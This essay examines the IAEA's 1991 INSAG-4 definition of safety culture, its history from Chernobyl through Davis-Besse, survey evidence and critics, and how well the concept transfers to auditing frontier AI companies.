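# INSAG-4's definition of safety culture and its use for AI companies

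## From Chernobyl to INSAG-4: what the 1991 report says

Safety culture means the attitudes, habits and arrangements that lead an organization to take its own hazards seriously. The term comes from nuclear power. Its standard definition appeared in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), a report of about thirty pages usually called by its series number, INSAG-4. Other hazardous industries adopted the term, and in recent years people have begun to apply it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its usefulness there depends a good deal on what it meant in 1991 and on how far outsiders could check whether an organization has a safety culture.

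The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that publishes nuclear safety standards. Its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) is a panel of experts that advises the agency's Director General. INSAG began work in 1985 and had 13 to 15 members at a time until 2002, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *The New INSAG* (2004). INSAG's reports are expert opinion, and INSAG-4 was published on the Director General's authority alone, whereas the IAEA's safety standards are approved by its Board of Governors.

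### The accident and the first account of it

On 26 April 1986 the reactor in Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine, still spinning after they had cut off its steam, could supply power until the emergency diesel generators took over. The plan called for a reactor output of 700 to 1000 megawatts of heat. Output fell far below that, and the operators could bring it back only to 200 megawatts. To do so, they had to withdraw most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction. At that level, in this type of reactor, the RBMK, more steam in the cooling water raised the power, which in turn made more steam. When the test began, the flow of coolant dropped, steam built up and the power rose uncontrollably. By Soviet calculations it reached 100 times its normal full value within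 four seconds. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders had died by the time INSAG reported, and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people.

Soviet scientists presented their explanation of the accident at a meeting in Vienna in late August 1986. INSAG wrote its first report in a week, finishing the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, by 5 September. INSAG-1 largely followed the Soviet account, in which operators had repeatedly made errors and broken rules, and the reactor's peculiarities had amplified the effects. It placed the root cause in the "human element". Its remedies included a "nuclear safety culture", a term it put in quotation marks, to supplement formal procedures and work alongside disciplinary measures. It also called for better training, audits to prevent complacency, and a permanent awareness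 among all personnel of the possible effects of any deviation from procedure.

That was the first time the term appeared, and INSAG did not define it. In context, it referred to something that the people running a plant should have and that the crew at Chernobyl had lacked.

### From a phrase to a definition

INSAG returned to safety culture in the IAEA's *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants* (1988), or INSAG-3, where it called the concept "crucial". It described the concept in terms of the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work affects plant safety, and of "an all pervading safety thinking". This wording is warmer than the 1986 version, but it is hard to see how an inspector would use it.

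Readers seem to have had the same trouble. The agency invited comments on INSAG-3 and received more than 56 sets from 25 countries. The IAEA's *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, printed in the agency's Bulletin in 1989, gives INSAG's evaluation of them. It reports that safety culture drew many comments, and that INSAG was already working on the subject separately and would extend that work beyond plant operation. Some commenters wanted a definition that could be used to confirm, in a specific instance, that a safety culture was working. INSAG responded with INSAG-4, published in February 1991.

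INSAG wrote its definition of safety culture for INSAG-4, nearly five years after the accident, though people often mistakenly date it to 1986 and credit it to INSAG-1. According to the foreword to INSAG-4, the two earlier reports had introduced and expanded the term, but its meaning "was left open to interpretation" and guidance on how to assess it was lacking. The term was already in wide use by then and, as INSAG admitted, there was no consensus on what it meant.

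### What INSAG later changed about Chernobyl

In November 1992, less than two years after defining safety culture, INSAG revised its account of the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, drew on two newer Soviet investigations and withdrew several of the violations INSAG had listed in 1986. INSAG had relied on oral statements by Soviet experts when it said that running the reactor below 700 megawatts was forbidden, but no rule forbade this. The operators had the Chief Engineer's permission to disconnect the emergency core cooling system. Normal procedures at low power required them to block the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, and INSAG no longer believed that this shutdown would have saved the reactor.

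INSAG now put more emphasis on the reactor's design in explaining the accident. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below it, so a fully withdrawn rod re-entering the core first pushed water out of the bottom and raised the reactivity there. An emergency shutdown could therefore initially make matters worse, and INSAG now thought that this had probably been decisive. The effect had come to light in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and announced design changes, but did not make them. The operators at Chernobyl also had no convenient reading of how much control-rod capacity remained in the core. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a cycle.

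INSAG did not retract INSAG-1. It still thought the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged", and it used its harshest word, "reprehensibly", for their decision to change the test procedure on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected even this criticism in a published reply in Nuclear Engineering International and blamed only the reactor's designers.

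INSAG had coined the term "safety culture" to name what the operators lacked, but much of the case against them no longer held. INSAG widened its diagnosis, attributing the accident to deficient safety culture at the plant and "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". This wider charge is fair by the standard of INSAG-4, which sets out duties for all of those bodies, and the Ignalina episode supports it rather well. But the diagnosis survived a large change in the facts, so it does not depend very closely on them. For example, in 1986 INSAG counted the disconnection of the emergency cooling system as a violation. In 1992 it accepted that the rules allowed the disconnection and believed that it had played no part in the accident, but still treated it as a sign of poor safety culture because the plant had run at half power for some 11 hours without a vital safety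 system. That may well be right, but whether someone took a permitted step too lightly is a matter of judgement, and an outsider cannot check it as easily as a breach of the rules.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

INSAG-4 defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals". What this assembly "establishes" is that "nuclear plant safety issues" get "the attention warranted by their significance", and that they get it "as an overriding priority".

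INSAG explained that it chose the phrase "characteristics and attitudes" to cover structure as well as attitude. Structure, such as reporting lines and budgets, is visible, while attitudes are not. Because the definition places these "in organizations and individuals", a company needs both proper arrangements and conscientious staff who think, and neither can substitute for the other.

The verb "establishes" makes the outcome part of the definition. If everyone at a plant cares about safety but serious problems still get lost between departments, the plant does not have a safety culture in this sense. Read strictly, the definition makes a "bad safety culture" a contradiction. Elsewhere, however, the report refers to an "effective" or "satisfactory" safety culture, which suggests that there could be other kinds.

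The most important phrase in the definition is "warranted by their significance", which requires attention to be proportionate. A missing log-book entry and a fault in the shutdown system are both safety issues, but they do not deserve the same response. The words "overriding priority" apply to this matching of attention to significance. They do not commit a plant to pursuing safety regardless of everything else, which would mean never operating it. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) repeats the definition and adds that an organization will always have to decide which issues come first, with the resources it has.

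The definition does not specify who judges significance, or by what measure. Ignalina shows why this matters. According to INSAG-7, there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which the rods would not work as intended could never arise. People who believed this gave the problem little attention because they wrongly judged that it warranted little. INSAG recognized part of this difficulty in its passage on training, which warns that issues may not get the attention they warrant because staff do not understand the risks. That warning covers workers who know less than the experts, but it is less helpful when the experts themselves are mistaken or disagree.

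INSAG-4 is similarly loose about the priority of safety over production. Paragraph 21 requires an operating organization, the body that runs a plant and carries formal responsibility for its safety, to state that safety has "the utmost priority" and that it comes before output and deadlines "if necessary". In paragraph 71 the statement need only convey that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives". The two paragraphs are consistent if "on occasion" means that conflicts are rare and safety takes priority whenever they occur. But a company could also satisfy the wording of paragraph 71 while putting production first in most conflicts. The appendix leans towards the stronger reading, since its questions include whether the policy expresses "the overriding demand for nuclear safety". INSAG did not specify when an override becomes necessary.

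### Three propositions and a matter of grammar

INSAG presented the definition as the first of three propositions. The second is that attitudes and habits of thought are generally intangible but lead to tangible manifestations, which can be used to test them. INSAG offered no study to support this second proposition, describing it as a "perception" from which it had started. Everything the report says about assessment depends on it.

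The third proposition is that sound procedures and good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. Duties important to safety also require alertness, thought, knowledge, judgement and a sense of accountability. This is in tension with the second proposition. If people can follow a practice mechanically, then seeing the practice does not establish that they have the right attitude, and the observer also has to look at how they carry it out.

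INSAG-4 describes ideal practices as if they were in current use, so a reader who opens it in the middle may mistake its statements for findings about nuclear plants in 1991. For example, it says that adequate resources "are devoted to safety" and that managers ensure that their staff are fully competent. Paragraph 15 explains that this wording follows the convention of INSAG-3, and that the circumstances described are the ones INSAG "seeks to promote". Comparing another industry's real conduct with INSAG-4 therefore means comparing it with an ideal that real nuclear plants might not meet.

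### What INSAG expected, from parliament to the control room

INSAG-4 describes two general components of safety culture, a framework for which management is responsible and the response of the staff who work within it. The framework begins above the company with legislation, the highest level affecting plant safety. Legislation should be backed by a regulator with enough staff, money and power to do its job without undue interference. The regulator needs a safety culture of its own. It should also leave the primary responsibility for safety with the operating organization, and write requirements that are clear without being unduly prescriptive. INSAG later judged, in INSAG-7, that the Soviet Union had no such strong and independent regulator in 1986.

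INSAG-4's requirements for a company start at the policy level. Senior management issues a safety policy statement to all staff and makes its commitment public. Large organizations set up an internal unit to scrutinize safety practices. The unit is independent of the people it oversees, reports to senior management and has the same standing as the other main functions. The company has enough experienced people for work to proceed "without undue haste or pressure". For self-regulation, it arranges regular reviews of its practices by competent people from outside the normal chain of command, and takes care that these do not look like attempts to find someone to blame. The board treats safety as an important agenda item.

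Managers turn this into daily practice. They define each person's responsibilities in writing, in enough detail that no task is left unassigned and no two people each assume the other is in charge. They train staff in the consequences of mistakes as well as in procedures. They do not base incentives on output alone, because production bonuses can work against safety. INSAG-4 treats errors mainly as a source of experience, and managers encourage people to report their own. This is a more careful approach than the 1986 talk of discipline might suggest. Repeated deficiency or gross negligence still calls for sanctions, but managers should not apply them in a way that teaches people to hide errors. INSAG-4 calls this "a delicate balance" without elaborating. Managers also audit training, appointments, working practices and changes to the plant, with help from outside experts.

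INSAG-4 divides the response of the individual into three parts: a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. For the questioning attitude, it lists eleven questions to ask before a task, including "Do I understand the task?", "Are there any unusual circumstances?" and "What can go wrong?" Asking them becomes largely automatic on routine jobs but should be deliberate on new ones. Rigour and prudence mean following the procedures, forgoing shortcuts, and stopping to think when a problem arises. Communication covers reporting both routine and unusual results and suggesting improvements. When INSAG wrote about Chernobyl again in 1992, it applied the same standard, noting that the operating staff "did not stop and think" when they found that they could not reach the planned power.

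Paragraphs 87 to 91 set out the duties of research and design organizations. Researchers follow work around the world that might upset the conclusions of a safety analysis, and make sure that the people accountable for safety hear of it in time. They stay alert to misuse or misinterpretation of their results. Designers who lack experience with a new technology may bring in outsiders who have it (INSAG's example is software), and they keep a formal channel for telling operators about anything that might invalidate an earlier analysis. One question in the appendix is what the "appeal route" is if the first notification has no effect. The Ignalina discovery needed such a route, because nobody acted on the warning that went out and the matter was apparently forgotten.

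### How an outsider might tell

INSAG said it went into detail because it expected most organizations to be satisfied with what they were already doing. "All will say: 'But this is what we do already'", it predicted in the summary. The later part of the report describes tangible evidence, meaning observable practices that can be used to judge the attitudes behind them. An appendix turns the same material into 143 numbered entries, many of which contain several questions.

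INSAG-4's questions vary greatly in how easily they can be checked. An outsider with access to the records could quickly answer some of them, such as whether the regulator's budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry, whether the corporate board has expertise in nuclear plant safety, whether there is a policy on overtime, and what the trends in outstanding deficiencies are. Others call for an example, which is harder to fake than a yes, such as a case in which attitude to safety was a significant factor in approving or refusing a promotion. Some depend almost entirely on judgement, such as whether control room staff show "a watchful and alert attitude at all times".

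INSAG meant the questions in the appendix to provoke thought and encourage self-examination, and declined to turn them into a yes/no checklist. It argued that no list could be comprehensive and that no long list could fit every circumstance. The third proposition gives another good reason, since people can tick boxes mechanically too. But the appendix therefore has no weights, no pass mark and no rule for interpreting mixed answers, so two honest assessors could agree on every answer for the same plant and still disagree about its safety culture.

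The best illustration of the method is a restart delayed for safety reasons, which appears in both paragraph 81 and the appendix. On an ordinary day, safety and production do not conflict, so no one can see whether a manager would put safety first. When a plant is ready to restart except for one unresolved safety question, waiting reduces output and the staff worry about the delay. What the manager then tells them lets them see which consideration comes first. INSAG asks whether managers "use the occasion" to make this plain.

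The example has limits as evidence. A plant with no delays may be very well run, or it may never stop for anything. If a regulator forced the delay, it is little evidence of the manager's commitment. INSAG also counted the conversation with the staff, more than the delay, as the sign of commitment. Learning about that conversation requires talking to the people who were in it, and INSAG accordingly proposed to examine attitudes through exchanges with staff at various levels. It also asked what access regulators have to a plant's documents, facilities and operating staff. An outsider without that access would see only the date of the restart and whatever the company chose to announce about it.

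## The concept tested: Davis-Besse, surveys and the critics

INSAG-4 gave the nuclear industry a definition and a long set of questions, and the IAEA spent the following decades building an assessment practice around them. Its first review teams worked from an expanded version of the questions. Alexander (2004) pointed out in *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* that the teams' guidelines told them to avoid grading but did not explain how to reach a conclusion from the answers. In 1998 the IAEA added a three-stage scheme in which an organization first sees safety as a matter of outside rules, then adopts it as its own goal, and eventually assumes that it can always improve. Later reviews were more thorough. According to Rolina, in *From Nuclear Safety Culture to Railway Safety Culture*, reviewers spend three weeks at a site, where they interview staff, run discussion groups and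 watch people work. They describe the culture before comparing it with the IAEA's framework, so that their idea of what it should be does not influence what they observe. The IAEA also requires senior managers to commission regular assessments. World Nuclear News reports in *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that the agency has since merged several sets of guidelines into one Harmonised Safety Culture Model, which it does not intend as a checklist.

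The IAEA made only a small change to the definition. Its 2016 safety requirements (GSR Part 2) replaced "nuclear plant safety issues" with "issues relating to protection and safety", which extends the sentence to hospitals, waste sites and other users of radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, changed it more. Its staff's 2009 draft, included in the comparison table *Safety Culture Definitions*, kept INSAG-4's sentence and added material about behaviour and security. The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) contains a version that came from a workshop with industry and the public. It defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals collectively commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

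This wording puts the conflict with production into the definition itself, which INSAG-4 did not do. But "emphasize" is weaker than "overriding priority", and the definition omits the phrase about attention "warranted by their significance". Proportionality appears only in the surrounding policy, which calls for a culture commensurate with the significance of a company's activities. This scales the culture to the size of the hazard, rather than the attention to the significance of each issue. The NRC also explains that the policy statement is not binding. Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* that the agency had declared positive safety cultures important without taking any step to require them.

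### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station near Toledo, Ohio, which FirstEnergy owned in 2002. Its reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, and the control rods enter the reactor vessel through nozzles in its steel head, a lid about six inches thick. In March 2002, inspectors found that some nozzles had cracked and that acid leaking from them had nearly eaten through the head. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, called this the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The leak had gone unchecked for more than four years, according to the trade magazine EHS Today.

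The NRC already knew in 2001 that nozzles of this kind could crack. It feared that one might break loose and let the coolant escape, and it wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by 31 December, as it recalled in a reply to its Inspector General (NRC, 2003). FirstEnergy preferred to wait for a maintenance shutdown planned for February. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reports that the company told the agency an earlier shutdown could be costly and could cause power shortages in Ohio. The NRC's staff prepared an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a campaigners' critique, they then reversed themselves and let the plant run until 16 February.

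The Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, concluded that its officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown and that they had considered the cost to the company. Considering cost fit one of the NRC's goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners, but was hard to reconcile with the reason for demanding inspections. The NRC's chairman sharply criticized the report, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. An NRC official told the broadcaster Ideastream, in *Regulating the NRC* (2002), that the staff had based its decision solely on the safety issue of the cracks, and that the agency would have closed the plant immediately had it known about the hole. The staff may have given some weight to cost and also sincerely believed that a few more weeks were safe.

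A separate task force looked at the longer history and judged the damage preventable. The summary *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* lists its explanations: the NRC, the owner and the industry had not followed up relevant experience from other plants; the NRC had not put together what it knew about this one; and the owner had failed to ensure that safety issues "would receive appropriate attention". The last explanation faults the owner in nearly the words of INSAG-4's definition. The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page.

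FirstEnergy had to satisfy the NRC before restarting the plant, and it committed in its restart plan to an outside review of the plant's safety culture. The consultants' report, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, 2003), came out about a year after the discovery. In 2006 the NRC changed its inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, to address safety culture more fully, according to its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page.

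Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, explain how the system worked a few years later. An inspector who found a fault, such as maintenance work without an approved order, could tag it with a broader weakness that contributed to it, such as poor control of work. Four findings with the same tag within twelve months made a theme. If the NRC also doubted that the plant was dealing with the theme properly, it declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue". The system added a counting rule to INSAG-4's idea of tangible evidence. This gave outsiders something to check, although choosing the tag and assessing the plant's response still took judgement.

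### What a reviewer could have seen in advance

INSAG-4's question about delays for safety reasons would have been useful at Davis-Besse in the autumn of 2001. An unresolved safety issue had come into conflict with production, and the company's arguments to the regulator showed that it favored production. The NRC could see this without knowing about the cavity. But the conflict came late. After years of leaking, the cavity was presumably large by December, so an inspection then would have found the damage about six weeks earlier but not prevented it.

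INSAG-4's interest in experience from elsewhere could have helped much sooner. Two cases of acid corroding a reactor head had occurred in 1987. According to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry considered in 1993 whether an undetected nozzle leak could cause extensive damage. It concluded that this was unlikely because someone would notice the leak first, and the NRC agreed. A reviewer could have asked how Davis-Besse would notice a leak, and when anyone had last looked at the bare metal. These are good questions with checkable answers, but a reviewer would need to know about boric acid to ask them. INSAG-4's general question, "What can go wrong?", would probably have drawn the reassuring answer given in 1993. The warning from Ignalina had met with similar reassurance.

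Much of the rest seems significant only in hindsight. Answers to questions about whether staff were watchful or managers committed probably would not have set Davis-Besse apart from other plants around 1999. The task force was surely right that an important issue had not received appropriate attention, but by then it knew which issue to look at.

### Surveys and plant performance

A fairer test would measure safety culture at many plants and compare the results with how the plants perform. An early literature review for the NRC found that such evidence was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence for nuclear plants. They worked at the NRC and at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own oversight body, so they had access to data that outsiders rarely see.

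In the summer of 2010 the survey's organizers invited 6,333 randomly chosen people to rate statements about their plant on a seven-point scale. Of these, 2,876 gave usable answers, at 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. The researchers cut the 110 statements to 60 and grouped those into nine factors: management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility, questioning attitude, communication, personal responsibility, priority of safety, and training. They then compared each site's average score with eleven performance measures for the same year and the next.

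The table gives the correlations between the overall score and seven of those measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Negative correlations are expected here, since a better score should go with fewer problems. An asterisk marks correlations that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.37* | −.27* |
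| Allegations made to the NRC | −.21 | −.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cross-cutting tag | −.39* | −.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −.27* | −.45* |
| Rate of events from human error | −.36* | −.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −.11 | −.31* |
| Rate of staff injuries | .01 | −.25 |

Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall survey score were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The significant correlations ranged from −.26 to −.45, so the survey score shared roughly 7 to 20 per cent of its variation with each measure. The association is real and moderate in size, but whether it appears depends on the measure and the year.

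The study does not show that a better culture makes a plant safer. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge this, since they had only one survey and could not separate cause from effect. Staff who know that their reactor has shut down unexpectedly may rate its culture lower as a result. A shortage of money could lower both morale and performance. The results for 2011 help somewhat because the survey came first, but a plant's problems often persist from year to year. None of the measures covers the kind of accident that safety culture is meant to prevent, because such accidents are too rare to analyse statistically.

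Surprisingly, the factor closest to INSAG-4's "overriding priority", which covers whether safety takes priority over production, never correlated with any measure more strongly than −.31. Questioning attitude, which covers whether people promptly identify and report problems, reached −.48 with the next year's allegations to the NRC. Personal responsibility was almost useless because hardly anyone denies having a duty to raise safety concerns, and its average was 6.54 out of 7. These differences between factors call for caution, though. Management commitment alone correlated at .98 with the overall score, so the survey may largely have measured a single general impression of each plant.

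Psychologists usually say that such a survey measures safety climate, meaning employees' shared perceptions of how their organization treats safety at one time. Morrow and colleagues summarize three earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), which found links of similar size between safety climate and accidents and injuries in other industries. In one of them, the link was stronger when climate was measured before the accidents (.35) than when it was measured afterwards (.22). This counts against the idea that the link exists only because accidents make people answer more negatively. But they also cite a five-year study in which climate predicted safety motivation, and through it behaviour, but not the next year's accident rate.

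A later nuclear study reported support for a link between safety culture and performance, but its evidence is much weaker than that conclusion suggests. Davyda Hammond, Adrienne King and colleagues compared two staff surveys, from 2017 and 2020, with 29 performance indicators at a contractor cleaning up nuclear waste at Hanford in Washington State (reprinted in King and Hammond's *Interpretive Guide*, 2023). Only 6 per cent of the correlations between culture and monthly performance were significant, and only 2 per cent of the quarterly ones, when chance should produce about 5 per cent. Some of the regressions gave strong results, but the quarterly analysis for 2017 fitted four culture factors to seven quarters of data, and with so few points almost any pattern can look strong.

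Several of the links were also the opposite of what would be expected. In 2020, for example, better leadership scores were associated with more unexpected events on site. The researchers suggested that visits by executives might distract workers, or that trust in leaders might make them complacent. Either may be true, but if good leadership can explain both fewer events and more events, an outsider can learn little from the survey score.

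Regulators have long been wary of scores. Rolina reports that an international workshop in 2007 warned against reducing safety culture to a number, partly because companies might try to improve the score instead of the culture. Nobody has established what score would count as healthy. The American results belonged to INPO, which shared them with the NRC under an agreement, so outsiders without such an agreement could not compare plants.

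### What the critics say

Researchers have objected to the concept of safety culture almost from the start. Wahlström, in *Some Cultural Flavors of Safety Culture*, told a nuclear conference in Vienna in 1995 that the concept was inherently vague, had weak ties to management research and neglected the balance between safety and economy. He thought people might even use the ambiguity to hide problems. Researchers never agreed on a definition, and *Safety Culture Definitions* lists nine that differ in substance. Frank Guldenmund's 2000 definition covers the aspects of an organization's culture that affect attitudes and behaviour related to raising or lowering risk. By that definition, even a reckless company has a safety culture, which INSAG-4's wording rules out.

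Defenders can reply that the lists of traits have converged even though the definitions have not. Nearly all the lists include a questioning attitude, open communication and commitment from leaders. This is a reasonable answer for someone designing a training course but a weaker one for an assessor, because a list of traits does not explain how the traits produce safety or which matters most when they conflict.

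Edgar Schein, the organizational psychologist whose model of culture the IAEA adopted, had a deeper objection. INSAG-4 treats safety culture as something an organization has, which management can build and inspectors can examine. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, Schein (2014) argues that culture is closer to what a group is, because it consists of assumptions the group has learned from its history and no longer notices. Safety, in his view, is a goal, and a goal cannot have a culture. He did not expect a questionnaire to reach those assumptions, and preferred a colleague's method of asking a group of workers which rules are important, whether it is ever acceptable to break them, and why. One crew in New York went without safety glasses in hot manholes because the glasses steamed up and they could not see their work, a reason that a survey would have missed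 while recording the rule and perhaps the violation.

The IAEA's longer reviews, which include interviews and discussion groups, partly meet this objection. Schein's practical advice is also closer to INSAG-4 than his theory is. He expected executives, designers and operators to work together on the risks that worry them most, and thought the new behaviour would eventually become part of the culture. But if he is right about how to assess a culture, an outsider needs weeks of access and the staff's trust, and can learn little from documents.

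Schein also doubted that a whole organization shares one set of assumptions about safety. Executives think about finance, engineers would like more back-up systems than the budget allows, and operators want enough people to do the job. He quotes an electricity crew member who accepted that one person could now do a job that used to take two, but said "it can't be done as safely". Such disagreements are partly about who gets to decide. Susan Silbey and Stian Antonsen both argued in 2009 that discussions of safety culture neglect power and conflicting interests. If everyone is assumed to share the same values, an accident looks like a failure of attitude, and the people nearest the machinery are the easiest to blame.

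INSAG's first report on Chernobyl is a good example of this. INSAG-4 is not, because it begins with legislators, regulators and boards, and using it only against workers is a misuse. Still, its questions about attitude suit a control room better than a negotiation. The decision to postpone the inspection at Davis-Besse came out of negotiations between the company and its regulator, and a perfect questioning attitude among the maintenance staff would not have changed it.

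Another complaint, which Carl Rollenhagen raised in the title of a 2010 article, *Can focus on safety culture become an excuse for not rethinking design of technology?*, is that talk of culture draws attention away from machines. The worry has some basis, since the IAEA itself suggested in 1998 that investing in safety culture could be beneficial at facilities "designed to earlier standards". That is sensible only if the operator also improves the design. At Chernobyl, better control rods would have done more good than better attitudes among the operators. But culture still matters to design, because somebody has to notice a design fault and insist on fixing it, and INSAG-4 gives designers that duty. Culture and design compete mainly for money and management time, so an assessor could reasonably ask what the company has spent on each.

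Perhaps the most serious objection is that the explanation can be circular. Investigators infer from an accident that the safety culture was poor, then use the poor culture to explain the accident. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster, applied this reasoning to a whole country. In the English edition of the inquiry's report, he traced the disaster to ingrained habits of Japanese culture, including obedience and a reluctance to question authority. But the people who ran Japan's other nuclear plants had grown up in the same culture, and one of those plants, Onagawa, shut down safely even though it was closer to the earthquake's epicentre. Schein thought the culture of Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant, clearly differed from the way other Japanese plants handled safety.

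The narrower claim that a weak safety culture contributed to an accident can still be sound. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), written by an American expert committee, also named the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture as an important contributing factor. Such a finding explains something only if evidence from outside the accident supports it. That evidence could be an earlier survey, a warning that managers received and set aside, or a recorded decision. The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse meets that standard because the NRC and FirstEnergy agreed to the delay before anyone found the hole.

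## Proposals to bring safety culture to AI companies, and how well it transfers

By 2023, people worried about AI were asking its developers for a safety culture. At first they mostly borrowed the phrase and some familiar traits, such as a questioning attitude and open communication, without INSAG-4's definition. They wanted companies to appoint a chief risk officer, have internal auditors report to the board, prepare for incidents, and put at least 30 per cent of their research scientists on safety. An outsider could check that last figure only if someone had first defined safety research. Training a chatbot to satisfy its users, for example, makes it both less abusive and more capable, so a company could count the work as either safety or capabilities research.

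### What the later proposals ask for

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) quote a definition of safety culture that the IAEA published in 2016. It keeps INSAG-4's phrases "overriding priority" and "warranted by their significance", but adds behaviours to the characteristics and attitudes, which helps assessors a little because behaviour is easier to observe. The paper's main proposal is that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their risks are below set limits. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance that biological weapons made with AI cause a major security crisis. Most of the proof would be technical, but safety culture would contribute. The paper suggests that a company might need a high enough safety culture score from independent assessors, and cites the IAEA's review missions as an example.

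The IAEA's practice is an awkward model for this because its first reviewers were told not to grade. Survey scores at American nuclear plants correlated only weakly with ordinary performance, so even a very good score could do little to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. An assessment could be more useful for identifying companies with a poor safety culture. If it found that a company ignores its own warnings, a regulator would have good reason to distrust the rest of the company's evidence.

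Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the same later wording and propose a treaty under which member countries would regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Government institutes would test the models, and accredited private auditors would check whether the developer had adequate risk management procedures and a safety culture. They think countries could introduce such audits fairly soon, since other dangerous industries already have them. They also cite research suggesting that audits of governance need less sensitive information than tests of models.

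That seems optimistic for culture, because the most revealing conversations at an AI company are likely to be about unreleased models and launch dates, which the company wants to keep from competitors. The treaty would also have governments pause a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but it sets no specific consequence for a poor safety culture.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) uses the term "risk culture", meaning roughly the norms by which people notice, report and act on risks. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One measure commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the code gives examples of what that might look like. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Staff report in anonymous surveys that they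 are comfortable raising concerns, and they use the internal reporting channels. These examples work much like INSAG-4's tangible evidence, and someone with access could check several of them. But they are only examples, and the code calls for a balanced approach to risk, which is weaker than INSAG-4's standard of making safety an overriding priority.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how an outsider would get access. Its summary also borrows the phrase "safety culture" without defining it. The paper proposes that independent auditors read governance records, interview staff and see how a company allocates its computing power. The allocation is especially worth checking because, under INSAG-4, a company should devote adequate resources to safety, and AI researchers can do little without computing power.

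They also set out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because auditors would rely less on what the company told them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors would monitor software continuously but assess governance and safety culture only periodically, on the assumption that these change slowly. This may be true of a nuclear plant with a stable workforce, but a fast-growing AI company's culture could change considerably between assessments.

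### Twelve companies on paper

Without that kind of access, outsiders can rate what companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organization, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. A safety framework is the policy that explains how a company will manage catastrophic risks.

Three of the criteria concern culture. For "tone from the top", the framework has to make clear that the company is strongly committed to managing risk. For "risk culture", it has to contain either a commitment to build one or some of its components, such as risk training and safety drills. For "speak-up culture", it needs clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to letting employees report violations. A score of 0 per cent means the framework does not mention the subject, 10 per cent that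 it barely acknowledges it, and 50 per cent that it covers it moderately well. The last column of the table gives the average of the other three.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
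| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

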